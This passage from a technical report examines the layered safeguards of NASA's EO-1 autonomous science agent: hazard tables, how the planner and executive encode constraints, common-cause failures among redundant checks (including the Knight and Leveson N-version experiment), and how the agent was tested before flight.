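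The lunar scan conflicts with the rule on turns. Hyperion views the moon directly, so its cover must be open while the satellite turns to sweep across the moon. The team did not publish whether the rule had an exception for lunar calibration or operators ran the procedure outside the agent's control.

### Three ways around the safeguards

The satellite could drift while a cover is open, for example because a reaction wheel has failed. CASPER and SCL would have no turn command to block, and the operations check may have covered only the planned orientation, so the flight software has to detect the drift and respond.

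By a rough calculation, EO-1 would need more than four minutes to swing its instruments from straight down to the sun at its specified turning rate of 15° a minute. From an altitude of 705 km, the edge of the Earth is about 64° from straight down, so the sun must be at least that far from the instruments' line of sight to be visible. If the satellite had already tilted by 22°, the most that Laser Focus World gives for imaging, it might need less than three minutes. A tumbling satellite could turn faster, and stray sunlight could enter the instruments earlier.

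An operator could also command a turn while the agent has a cover open. Commands from the ground go to the flight software without passing through SCL's scripts, so SCL's check would not block the turn. Operators might not notice the conflict, because the agent may have changed its plan since the last contact. Fault protection would again have to catch the error. Tran and colleagues include operator commands among the types of anomaly that occurred on EO-1.

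Finally, a cover might open when the satellite already points near the sun, for example after an interrupted solar calibration. The CASPER and SCL entries restrict turns, but they don't require the instruments to point safely away from the sun before a cover opens. The team may have included this constraint elsewhere in its models. If it did not, fault protection would react only after the cover had opened.

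In all three cases, the flight software is the only automatic safeguard in the table that clearly applies, so its exact response matters. According to *Spacecraft Bus*, fault protection can switch the satellite to a mode called sun acquisition, in which the instruments face away from the sun, or to a safe hold that a separate processor controls. If the instruments point straight at the sun, turning them directly away takes 12 minutes at the specified rate, though the exposure would end sooner, once the sun left their view. The team did not publish whether fault protection closes the covers before it starts the turn.

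### What a usable row needs

These gaps suggest what engineers should record for each risk. A usable row needs at least seven entries:

- **Hazard:** the dangerous state, in terms that someone can measure. "Hyperion collects data for more than 19 minutes" is better than "on too long", if data collection is what heats it.
- **Causes:** the separate ways the hazard could arise. A row that listed drift, operator commands and badly timed cover openings would have made the gaps in the sun-exposure column easier to see.
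- **Commands:** every command that can create or end the hazard. For sun exposure, these include opening and closing a cover as well as turning the satellite.
- **Constraint:** the exact condition, with its threshold, its margin for delays, its exceptions and any assumption it depends on, such as a cool start. Engineers then code this condition into the agent's models.
- **Layer:** the team or software that enforces the constraint, the measurement it uses and when it checks.
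- **Response:** what happens after a violation, in what order and how quickly, and the state in which it leaves the satellite.
- **Test:** a case that shows each safeguard working by itself. To test the flight software's shutdown of Hyperion, engineers have to suppress the planned turn-off, the retry and SCL's rule. Otherwise, one of those will stop the instrument first.

The EO-1 sample table has no entry for tests, although *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent* describes test cases for each constraint. NASA's *System Safety Implementation Plan* provides for a hazard report form and a log for tracking verification, so a project can keep test results outside the table as long as each row refers to them.

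### A further row: the data recorder

The team's full analysis may have contained these details. Papers by Cichy et al. and Tran et al. cite a 2003 document, *EO 1 Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment Safety Analysis Document*, but a web search for its exact title finds only papers that cite it and no public copy. NASA JPL also removed the detailed command sequences from its public report because of export controls. Outsiders can therefore read the analysis of only two risks and cannot trace either one to the full list of commands.

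The team did publish enough about the data recorder to sketch another row. The recorder holds at most 63 files and is normally cleared after its contents are sent to the ground. Cichy and colleagues expected no more than five observations between downlinks. The file limit would matter only if observations averaged more than 12 files each, or if the recorder still held old files.

The row below is an example written for this report. Its file limit and basic CASPER and SCL checks come from the published models, and its other entries are suggestions.

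| Entry | Data recorder file limit |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A recording would take the recorder above 63 files |
| Possible effect | EO-1 loses an image; the recorder's engineers need to confirm whether the extra file could also crash its processor |
| Causes | A downlink fails and the old files remain; CASPER's file count is wrong; an operator adds a recording that is not in the plan |
| Commands | Start recording; clear the recorder |
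| Constraint | Files already stored + new files ≤ 63 |
| Operations | Add up the files expected between clearings before sending observation requests |
| CASPER | Reserve space for the new files, and change the plan if the total would exceed 63 |
| SCL | Read the current file count just before recording, and block the recording if the total would exceed 63 |
| Flight software | Find out whether the recorder safely rejects a 64th file; if it does not, consider adding that protection |
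| Response | Skip the recording, stop the instruments, close any open covers and report the reason to the ground |
| Tests | With 60 files stored, allow a recording of three files and block one of four; raise the count after CASPER has planned, and confirm that SCL blocks the recording |

Suppose five observations of 12 files each have left 60 files on the recorder. The next downlink fails, so the files stay there. CASPER had planned a sixth observation assuming the recorder would be empty. Just before the recording starts, SCL adds 12 to 60, gets 72 and blocks the command. The covers may already be open by then, so the response has to include closing them.

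The possible effect is the hardest entry to complete. A lost image would be tolerable, but the agent runs on the recorder's processor, so an extra file that crashed the processor could also stop the agent while a cover was open. An engineer who knows the recorder's software would have to rule this out before treating lost data as the only risk of exceeding the limit.

The row also does not cover every recording failure. NASA JPL reports that in December 2004, mission planners gave two consecutive scenes the same file number, and the recorder could not store the second. A limit on the number of files would not prevent that error, so the table needs a separate constraint that no two scenes may share a file number until the recorder is clear.

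## How are the constraints written so that the agent can obey them?

A hazard table gives limits in words, such as "no more than 63 files on the recorder", so engineers have to rewrite them in a form that software can test. On EO-1 they wrote constraints into separate models for the planner, CASPER, and the executive, SCL. Both programs were mature before the experiment, so most of the development effort went into the models, according to Cichy and colleagues.

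### What the planner's model contains

CASPER's model describes what the satellite can do and how each action changes its condition. CASPER keeps a timeline for each state or resource, which is a forecast of its value from now to the end of the plan. Chien, Tran and colleagues (2010), in *Timeline-Based Space Operations Scheduling with External Constraints*, describe the main elements of a later, upgraded version:

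- **Activities** are things the satellite can do, such as taking an image. Each has parameters, such as its duration.
- **Decompositions** break an activity into smaller ones. An imaging sequence includes steps that prepare Hyperion and ALI beforehand and others that follow the image.
- **States** take one value from a fixed list. The recorder's modes include record, playback, idle and standby, and only some changes between them are legal. An activity can require a state or change it.
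- **Resources** are quantities with a limit. An activity uses power only while it runs, but the files it records take up space until another activity deletes them.
- **Timing constraints** set the order of activities and the gaps between them. Hyperion's covers must open 28.5 seconds before an image starts, and the instrument settings must be in place 4.5 seconds before. The team altered some of its published constants for export control, so the real gaps may differ.

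Engineers can express quite different rules with these elements. To stop two imaging sequences from overlapping, the team defined a resource with a capacity of one, which each sequence occupies while it runs. The amount of data an image produces depends on a parameter:

data recorded = base amount + rate × imaging time

In these terms, CASPER's overheating safeguard in the hazard table is a decomposition with a timing constraint, and its sun-exposure safeguard is a state requirement.

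### How the executive's model differs

SCL's scripts and rules use a database in which each record holds the current value of one sensor, resource or equipment mode. When a value changes, a rule can run another script. SCL's model is more detailed than CASPER's, and a script may contain only a few commands.

SCL generally does not forecast, so at 10:00 it can confirm that the recorder has room for the recording about to start, but not that another recording planned for 11:40 will fit.

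### How CASPER repairs a plan

CASPER removes conflicts from a plan one at a time, by a method called iterative repair. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, explain it with a set of new observations that need more recorder memory than the satellite has. The steps are:

1. Add the new requests to the plan and compare the timelines with the constraints. Each violation is a conflict.
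2. Choose one conflict.
3. Choose a type of change. CASPER can move, add or remove an activity, expand it into detailed steps, or collapse those steps again.
4. Choose which activity to change and, if it is moving, a new start time.
5. Make the change, update the timelines and look for conflicts again.
6. Repeat until no conflicts remain.

Weighted rules of thumb guide the choices. In an invented example using the file limit, the recorder contains 40 files on Monday morning. Observations A and B will each add 12, and the satellite will send its data down and clear the recorder at 12:30.

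| Time | Event | Files in the first plan | Files after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Start of plan | 40 | 40 |
| Monday 10:00 | Observation A | 52 | 52 |
| Monday 11:40 | Observation B | 64 | B has moved |
| Monday 12:30 | Downlink, then clear the recorder | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday 11:35 | New time for B | – | 12 |

In the first plan, the recorder would be one file over its limit from 11:40 until 12:30. CASPER could move or remove an observation, or add a downlink to clear the recorder before 11:40 if a ground station is in range. Suppose it moves B to Wednesday at 11:35, the next time the satellite passes over that target.

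CASPER then checks the whole plan again. The file conflict is gone, but a downlink of image data is already scheduled for Wednesday from 11:30 to 11:40, and EO-1 cannot take images during such a downlink. CASPER therefore moves the downlink to a later ground contact. If that causes no further conflict, the plan is finished.

As the example shows, a repair can create a new problem. The planner's telemetry included the number of conflicts before and after each change, so operators could see whether a repair had helped.

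Iterative repair does not guarantee the best plan. Tran and colleagues removed CASPER's optimisation functions from the flight version, along with its backtracking searches, which can undo earlier choices and try others. These removals affected the science more than safety, because CASPER could usually resolve a shortage by dropping an observation. Dropping only part of an observation could be dangerous, but the decomposition keeps Hyperion's turn-on and turn-off together.

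CASPER continues to repair the plan while the satellite carries it out. The instruments often collected data for several seconds longer than planned, which used more recorder memory than CASPER had forecast. CASPER then replaced its forecast with the measured value and repaired any conflicts this caused later in the plan.

Once CASPER commits to an activity, it locks the activity, sends it to SCL, and can no longer change it (Tran et al., 2005). If conditions change after that, the checks in SCL and the flight software have to stop an unsafe command.

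### Turning planner constraints into executive checks

If engineers write the same constraint twice by hand, the two versions may disagree. The EO-1 team therefore generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. Cichy and colleagues describe three kinds of translation:

- If an activity uses a resource, SCL checks that enough of it is available before the activity starts.
- If an activity requires a state, SCL checks that the satellite is in that state.
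- If activities must run in sequence, SCL's script runs them in that sequence.

The file limit is an example of the first kind. In CASPER's model, the activity that starts a recording reserves the number of new files it will create. From this, the team generated an SCL check equivalent to:

existing files + new files ≤ 63

In the Monday example, the sum for observation B is 52 + 12 = 64, so SCL would block the recording even if CASPER had miscounted. The generated check also requires the total to be at least 1.

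The printed check also contains the name `wrmfreebl`, which probably refers to free memory blocks, but it shows no limit or comparison for it. The team may have shortened the line for publication or made a printing error. In either case, the listing would not be an exact copy of the flight code.

The published Hyperion calibration shows the other two kinds of translation:

| Requirement | In CASPER's model | In SCL's script |
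|---|---|---|
| The recorder is in record mode | `wrmwmode must_be "rec"` | `wrmwmode = rec` |
| The cover is in the right position | `ycovrstat must_be "closed"` | `ycovrstat = closed` |
| Data collection stops after the calibration time | The stop activity begins `caldur` seconds after the start activity begins | Run the start activity, wait `caldur` seconds, run the stop activity |

SCL's script allows five seconds for the recorder and the cover to reach the required states. It checks their states only before data collection starts, so a separate rule would have to detect a cover that moved during the calibration.

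The timing may also differ slightly between the two versions. CASPER measures the calibration time from the beginning of the start activity. If SCL starts counting only after that activity ends, the calibration will run a little longer than CASPER planned. The extra few seconds would rarely matter, but engineers should include them in the margin when an activity runs close to a thermal limit.

Automatic translation keeps the two models consistent, but it also copies any mistake in CASPER's model into SCL's checks.

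### The cover that is both open and closed

In the calibration example, Cichy and colleagues write that Hyperion's cover must be open during the calibration. The comments in CASPER's model and SCL's script match this, but the code in both requires the cover to be closed.

An earlier workshop version of the paper, by Chien and colleagues, has the same contradiction. Its text and comments require an open cover, but both pieces of code test for a closed one, so the mismatch didn't come from a typing error in the later version.

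The code is more likely to be right than the comments. The 2010 paper by Chien and colleagues states that ALI needs a closed cover for dark calibrations, which measure the detectors' signal without outside light, and an open cover for science images. ALI's covers also stay closed for calibrations with its internal lamp. Folkman, Pearlman and colleagues list both internal and solar calibration for Hyperion in *EO-1/Hyperion hyperspectral imager design, development, characterization, and calibration*. A closed cover would make sense for internal calibration, and the first calibration that the agent commanded, in October 2003, was a dark calibration. But ALI's rule may not apply to Hyperion, and the flight code may have differed from the published listing.

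If this calibration needed an open cover, the published code would produce a useless calibration image, which the team could tolerate. The opposite mistake could be more serious. If a calibration needed a closed cover but the model required an open one, CASPER might schedule a command to open the cover, because it can add activities to resolve a conflict. This would expose the instrument when its engineers expected it to be protected.

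A reviewer could easily miss such an error. Someone who reads only the comments would believe that the code requires an open cover. Comparing CASPER's model with SCL's script wouldn't reveal the error either, because the team generated one from the other and the two agree. To find it, a reviewer has to compare the code with Hyperion's calibration procedure and with records of the cover's position during past calibrations.

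The reviewer also needs to know what the code means by "closed". Tran and colleagues report that Hyperion's cover has two measurements, one that shows only whether it is open or closed and one that shows how far it has opened. `ycovrstat` is probably the first. If so, someone has to find out which value it gives when the cover is in its separate position for solar calibration.

### What the team left out of the planner's model

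Some constraints were too complicated for CASPER to handle on board, so people on the ground calculated when EO-1 would pass over each target and managed the momentum of its reaction wheels. The wheels must stay below a maximum speed, and images are better when the wheels spin near an ideal speed. EO-1 can slow them with a magnetic device, but this takes tens of minutes.

Originally, the satellite pointed straight down and stopped its wheels between images. Each image therefore started from the same condition, and CASPER could plan it without accounting for the turns made for the previous one. This was simple but wasted a lot of time.

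The upgrade that Chien and colleagues described in 2010 allowed up to four images in a row without this reset. Separate ground software calculated which combinations were possible, and the planner chose from those. The team called these limits "external constraints" because the planner's model did not contain them.

The ground software took about 20 seconds to solve a typical request on a fast workstation. EO-1's agent could use about 5 million instructions per second, while Chien and colleagues put a typical desktop computer in 2005 at 2,000 to 3,000 million. At that ratio, the same calculation would take roughly two to three hours on board, and longer if the workstation was faster than a typical desktop.

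The results were also hard to turn into simple rules. The software used rules of thumb to search for suitable turns and could miss a solution, so it might find a way to photograph targets A, B and C in that order but no way to photograph B and then C. For the same reason, if the planner drops one image from an approved group, the turns for the remaining images may not be valid, so someone needs to check the shorter group as well.

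The team also had to limit the detail in CASPER's model. Each observation contained more than 78 activities, so a week with 100 observations had over 7,800. According to NASA JPL, the team had no funding for major changes to the planning software, so it designed a model that needed few rounds of repair. The model had only a handful of resources, which let CASPER produce a plan in tens of minutes.

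Tran and colleagues also reduced the program's size to save memory. They removed a component for modelling complex states and resources, which EO-1 did not need, and replaced some data structures with simpler ones that used less memory but were slower to search. These changes, compiler settings and the removal of the unused search functions cut the program from 12 MB to 5 MB.

Hyperion's temperature shows what a simple model can miss. The instrument has two imaging modules that heat and cool at different rates, but a single power control. One of them can take about 12 hours to cool fully, so its temperature depends on observations from much earlier. In the 2010 paper, Chien and colleagues compare three ways to model this:

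| Method | Computing cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each image uses a fixed amount of "temperature" until a set cooling period ends | Grows with the number of overlapping images | Very poor for many images close together |
| The cooling period also depends on the time since the previous image | Grows with the number of overlapping images | Better, but ignores most of the earlier heating |
| Temperature rises or falls at each time step, depending on whether the instrument is on | Grows with the length of the plan | Best of the three |

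A simplified form of the third method adds a fixed number of degrees for each minute that Hyperion is on and subtracts a fixed number for each minute that it is off. The plan breaks the constraint if the total ever exceeds the maximum temperature. To cover a week in one-minute steps, the planner would have to calculate 10,080 values for each module and recalculate many of them whenever it moved an observation.

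The team's upgraded scheduler needed more computation for longer plans, which suggests that it used this third method. The same thermal model ran on the ground and on board. In tests on four weekly schedules, the upgraded ground scheduler scheduled an average of 217 images a week, compared with 130 for the old one. Chien and colleagues attribute the increase to better management of the instruments' temperature and fewer resets between images.

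### Limiting the probability of breaking a constraint

CASPER tests a plan against one forecast. If the forecast is wrong, CASPER updates it and repairs the plan, but it does not calculate beforehand how likely the plan is to break a constraint. *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that calculates this probability in advance.

They applied it to GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure the Earth's gravity field. Air resistance slowly lowers their orbit, and it does so faster when the sun is active because solar radiation expands the upper atmosphere. The satellites can raise their orbit by firing thrusters, but they have little fuel. A planner has to decide when to use it without knowing how active the sun will be.

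Rommel and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. It has five main parts:

- **States:** the satellites' altitude, their remaining fuel and the time since their last manoeuvre. The model divides altitudes from 300 to 500 km into 1,500 steps and fuel into 500, which gives 750,000 combinations before it counts the time since the last manoeuvre.
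- **Actions:** do nothing, or raise the orbit by one of several amounts. The planner can act once a month.
- **Transitions:** the probability of reaching each possible next state, given uncertain solar activity and uncertain results from the thrusters.
- **Reward:** a score for the quality of the gravity data. It is higher at higher altitudes and lower in orbits that keep passing over the same parts of the Earth.
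- **Horizon:** the period from May 2018 to December 2029.

The safety rule has two parts. The satellites must never drop below 300 km, and after a manoeuvre they must not make another in the next two monthly steps. The planner looks for a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state and month. The aim is to:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to Pr(the satellites obey the safety rule throughout) ≥ 1 − δ

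Here δ is the highest acceptable probability of breaking the rule. If δ is 0.01, for example, the satellites must have at least a 99% chance of obeying it for the whole mission.

The method first finds the policy with the highest expected reward and ignores the probability limit. It starts at the final month and works backwards using this equation:

V(s, h) = maxₐ [R(s, a, h) + Σ T(s′ | s, a, h) × V(s′, h + 1)]

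V(s, h) is the best expected reward from month h onwards, starting in state s. R is the immediate reward for action a, and T is the probability of moving to state s′. The sum covers every possible next state.

The planner then calculates the probability that this policy will obey the safety rule, and accepts the policy if the probability is at least 1 − δ. The planner therefore uses the limit only to check a policy it has already chosen. If the policy fails, these two steps do not produce a safer one.

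The printed equation for the safety calculation also has a problem, because it uses the safest available action at each step instead of the action the policy would choose. Suppose the policy chooses to do nothing, which has a 90% chance of staying safe, while a manoeuvre would have a 99% chance. The printed equation would give 99%. The program Rommel and colleagues ran may have used the correct action, but a reviewer would need to check, as with Hyperion's cover.

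With solar activity fixed at its expected level, the policy raised the orbit about every six months, and the final altitude was slightly below 450 km. When the model included uncertainty, the final altitude ranged from below 300 km to 475 km and averaged 410 km. In the worst case, the fuel ran out in early 2025. The separate safety calculation gave an almost zero probability of falling below 300 km and a 95% chance of finishing above 425 km.

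These results are inconsistent if they all describe the same distribution. If 95% of outcomes are above 425 km and almost all the rest are above 300 km, the average must be at least about 419 km. The 410 km figure may come from a single "average" scenario, but Rommel and colleagues do not explain the difference. The near-zero risk estimate therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

The probability also covers only the uncertainties included in the model. GRACE-FO's thruster system has a leak, but Rommel and colleagues left leaks out because they attribute them mainly to the daily control of the satellites' orientation. They also left out collision-avoidance manoeuvres.

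The same method would be hard to use for all of EO-1's decisions. The EO-1 team's tests described the satellite's starting condition with 22 parameters. Even if 21 of them had only two possible values and the file count had 64, there would be about 134 million combinations. Engineers would also need a probability for each change from one state to another. They can use decades of measurements to estimate how solar activity varies, but they have no similar record of how often a cover sticks or an operator changes the satellite's state between two planned activities.

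## Do several layers of safeguards protect independently?

Engineers add layers so that one layer can catch another's mistake. NASA JPL describes EO-1's three layers as providing "triple redundant safety checks" and lists them among the measures that reduced the risk of losing the satellite.

Three checks are much safer than one only if they seldom fail together. A **common-cause failure** is a single error or event that defeats several safeguards at once.

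### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

This example reuses the invented rates from Hyperion's fault tree: three checks that each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, and so fail together once in a million times if they are independent. Now suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that all three rest on the same wrong limit. The probability becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. The shared mistake now accounts for nearly all of the risk, so better or additional checks hardly reduce it:

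| Change to the example | Chance that every check fails |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Add a fourth check that uses the same limit | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Make each check ten times as reliable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Make the shared mistake ten times less likely | About 1 in 10,000 |

On EO-1, such a mistake might concern Hyperion's 19-minute limit. Suppose damage begins after 17 minutes. CASPER, SCL and the flight software's timer would all accept an 18-minute run while working as designed, and they would keep accepting such runs until someone corrected the limit.

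### What the EO-1 layers shared

The three automatic layers differed in some respects and overlapped in others:

| | CASPER | SCL | Fault protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of limits | Operations documents, timing spreadsheets, list of fault monitors | The same documents; some checks generated from CASPER's model | The satellite's original engineers |
| Review | EO-1 engineers and operators | The same people | An earlier, separate test plan |
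| Knowledge of the satellite's state | Forecasts, updated from SCL's database | SCL's database | Monitors on the main computer |
| Processor | Recorder's computer | Recorder's computer | Main computer |

CASPER and SCL were far from independent. An error in the operations documents could enter both models, and a reviewer who missed it in one would probably miss it in the other. A crash of the recorder's computer would stop both programs. Generating SCL's checks from CASPER's model kept the two consistent, but any error in that model, such as a mistake in the published rule for Hyperion's cover, would carry over to the checks, and they could not catch it.

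Fault protection was more independent, because engineers had built it before the agent existed and it ran on a different computer. In November 2003, when the agent's tasks caused the recorder's computer to reset, a monitor on the main computer switched the recorder off.

But Cichy and colleagues also used the list of fault monitors to find limits for the agent. If an original engineer had set a monitor's threshold too high, the team could have copied the error into CASPER and then into SCL. All three layers would then have used the same dangerous value, even though different people had written the code.

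The layers may also have shared sensors. If SCL and fault protection both relied on a cover sensor that wrongly showed "closed", neither would have stopped the satellite from turning towards the sun with the cover open.

### Checks missing from the executive

A safeguard listed in the hazard table could also be missing in practice. The team left out several of SCL's checks on time-critical commands because data reached SCL at varying rates. NASA JPL acknowledges that without these checks, SCL lost its ability to issue "safe" commands and sent commands much as the original flight software would have.

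Suppose a command must go out within one second, but SCL receives the relevant measurement only every four seconds. SCL can wait and send the command late, or it can check an old value. With an old value, the check can pass a command it should block. This happened in August 2004, when SCL let through a command to stop the recorder because its data on the instruments was out of date.

NASA JPL does not identify the commands that lost their checks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the omissions affected either of the two published risks. In the invented example, removing one of three independent checks would raise the chance of joint failure from one in a million to one in 10,000. The commands that lost their checks may also have left the other layers little time to react.

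### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

One possible remedy is to have different people write each safeguard. N-version programming takes this idea furthest: several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a voter normally accepts the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls and some Swedish railway signals used pairs of separately written programs.

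In January 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a test of whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another.

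Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But they failed together far more often than independence would predict. The expected figures below come from multiplying the programs' individual failure rates:

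| Result in one million cases | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more programs failed | About 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more programs failed | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

Knight and Leveson found two test cases on which eight programs failed at once. They rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Their test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject it at the 99% confidence level.

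About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line both when the angle between them is zero and when it is 180°.

Similar teaching does not seem to explain the joint failures, since each shared fault that Knight and Leveson first analysed occurred in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at JPL, also made several of the same mistakes as others. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures partly to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, but Knight and Leveson judged that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in their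 specification, which had already been corrected in an earlier experiment.

They suggested instead that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Suppose two programs never fail on 99% of inputs, but each has a 10% chance of failing on each of the remaining 1%, the hard ones. Each program's overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying those rates predicts that both will fail on 1 input in a million, but both will fail on 1 in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%). For EO-1, the hard cases might be unusual procedures such as solar calibration, where the engineers writing different layers could all overlook the same exception.

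The redundancy still helped. Any one of EO-1's layers could block a dangerous turn without a vote, so the closest comparison is how often all three programs in a group of three failed on the same case. From the published counts, this happened on average about once in a million cases, compared with 700 in a million for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have happened about once in six billion cases.

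These figures do not transfer directly to EO-1, because the student programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long and all solved the same problem, while CASPER, SCL and fault protection did different jobs. But the experiment does show that the fact that different people wrote the programs is, on its own, a weak reason to multiply their failure rates.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students at UCLA objected that the experiment's programming process was casual and its acceptance test too small. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with rules to isolate the teams, protocols for communication and explicit requirements for diversity. In a UCLA study of six programs, the researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

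In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They had isolated their programmers, some of whom were 3,000 miles apart. They argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not published a statistical test of independence.

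The best evidence in the reply comes from a separate NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose researchers included John Kelly, one of the critics. They used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. A stricter process may reduce shared mistakes, but this result makes it hard to blame them all on careless students. Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate 30-fold, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

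Testing cannot easily show whether a particular spacecraft's safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To show with 95% confidence that three checks fail together less than once in a million trials, engineers would need about three million trials without a joint failure. EO-1's agent had collected just over 3,000 images by August 2005, and most of them would not have needed a safeguard to intervene.

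### How NASA now treats common causes

NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) recommends that engineers divide a spacecraft's electronics into **fault containment regions**. A region is a group of components that share hardware, such as a processor or power supply, so one fault could affect them all. Engineers count all failures inside a region as one. If a system must tolerate f failures, engineers must spread its critical functions over at least f + 1 regions.

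By this rule, EO-1's three automatic layers would count as at most two regions, because CASPER and SCL ran on the same computer. They could tolerate losing one region, but not two. NASA wrote the guidance for crewed spacecraft, so EO-1 would not have had to meet it, but its counting method is still useful.

Engineers then look for causes that could defeat several regions at once. NASA lists four common sources, all of which could apply to a satellite like EO-1:

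- **Software:** two regions use the same code or compiler.
- **Hardware:** two regions use the same design, as EO-1's identical computers did.
- **Physical space:** a fire or a burst of solar particles reaches both regions.
- **External resources:** both regions depend on the same power, clock or reset signal.

Engineers do not normally count data links as shared hardware when they draw the regions, so two separate regions could receive the same false measurement. A further common-cause analysis has to find such problems. NASA asks analysts to include the flow of information, as well as errors in requirements, design, operation and maintenance. A wrong 19-minute limit would belong in this analysis.

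Independent safety and reliability engineers typically do this analysis. They should have a first version ready by the critical design review, before the project builds the hardware, and update it as the design develops. NASA may accept some remaining common causes of failure, depending on the project's risk tolerance, but analysts must assess how likely and harmful each one is. The guidance deals mainly with physical faults, so an agent's team would still need its own way to find mistakes shared by two planning models.

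NASA also warns against assuming that a safeguard will detect every failure. In its example of a main computer with a backup, the predicted reliability over a year is 62% higher if the model assumes the backup takes over after every failure than if it allows for undetected failures. A calculation for EO-1 would likewise have to account for the checks that SCL lacked.

### When another layer adds protection

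A new layer helps most when it uses information that the other layers don't. In June 2005, CASPER's plan left out the command to close the covers, and SCL detected that they were open because it checked their measured state. A second check of the plan against CASPER's own model would have been less likely to catch the problem. Engineers could also give SCL one of the two measurements of Hyperion's cover and give fault protection the other.

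Measuring a different physical quantity also helps. Hyperion's temperature monitor could catch both a wrong time limit and a warm start, but it needs its own temperature limit, preferably from thermal tests. If engineers calculate that limit from the 19-minute figure, any error in the figure will affect the monitor too.

Having different people write the checks also helps, provided they do more than copy the same number. One engineer could take Hyperion's limit from the operations document while another works it out from the instrument's test data, and they could compare results before either writes a check. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programmers who share training or reference materials tend to make the same misinterpretations.

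Each extra layer can also block safe commands. If three checks each independently block one safe command in 100, together they block about 3% of safe commands. Blocking an observation loses an image, but blocking a command to close a cover could create the hazard the check was meant to prevent.

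## How are the safeguards tested before the agent takes control?

Because an agent generates its commands in orbit, engineers have to test how it behaves across many possible situations. The EO-1 team tested a sample of these on the ground, then gave the agent control in stages. The team relied on reviews and tests rather than formal verification, a mathematical form of checking that researchers had applied to parts of Remote Agent.

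### Three properties to show

Cichy and colleagues set out to show three things:

1. CASPER's plans agree with its own model and with SCL's.
2. SCL issues no command that breaks one of the satellite's constraints.
3. Both models correctly describe the constraints of the real satellite.

The third property is the hardest to show. A program can check the first two by comparing the agent's output with a written rule, but checking the third requires people to compare the rule with the satellite, and nobody has a complete description of the satellite. If CASPER's model gave Hyperion a limit of 60 minutes instead of 19, the agent could obey its model in every test and still overheat the instrument.

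In 2003, before the agent flew, Chien and colleagues made the same point about black-box testing, which examines what a program does without looking at its code. Such tests can show that the agent follows the constraints in its model, but not that the constraints are right. Their version of the third property was also weaker, because it required the model to satisfy only the constraints listed in the safety review, not any that the review missed.

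The team tested the model against the satellite's records. It lined up old command sequences with the telemetry from the same period to find exactly when each command changed the satellite's state. It also fed the recorded effects back into the agent's software, as if the agent had sent the commands. Any difference between the recorded telemetry and the agent's version pointed to a possible error in the model. Like the comparison of old and new command sequences, this works only for situations the satellite has already been in.

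### Too many situations to test

Each test case covered seven days of operations. The team described a case with 22 parameters for the satellite's starting state, such as the position of each cover, and others for the week's work, such as the length of an image. Cichy and colleagues listed 14 parameters for the week's work, for a total of 36. NASA JPL later listed 16, for a total of 38, because it counted when a target comes into view and how long it stays in view as separate parameters.

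Even if each parameter has only two values, one normal and one failed, the number of combinations is enormous:

- 36 parameters: 2³⁶, or over 68 billion
- 38 parameters: 2³⁸, or about 275 billion

A test run took about two hours, so one machine would need about 16 million years to work through the smaller set.

The team had two months for testing, and NASA JPL reports that two-thirds of that time went to evaluating results and repeating old tests. That left time for about 2,400 new runs, which implies about ten machines running around the clock. Testing every combination of just the 16 parameters for the week's work, with two values each, would have required 65,536 runs.

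The team first reduced the number of tests by starting from a normal week and changing one parameter at a time. They chose five values for each parameter: the normal value, the two ends of the acceptable range, a minimum below it and a maximum above it. For the length of an image, the normal value would be 8 seconds, the ends of the range 3 and 13 seconds, and the minimum and maximum 0 and 60 seconds.

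With N parameters, this gives 5N tests. But N of them are the same test, in which every parameter has its normal value, so the number of different tests is

5N − (N − 1) = 4N + 1

For 38 parameters, that is 153 tests. If one fails, engineers know which change caused it. However, the tests cannot reveal a fault that occurs only when two unusual conditions are present at once, such as an open cover and a turn.

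To find those faults, engineers can test pairs of parameters. There are 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values:

703 × 25 = 17,575

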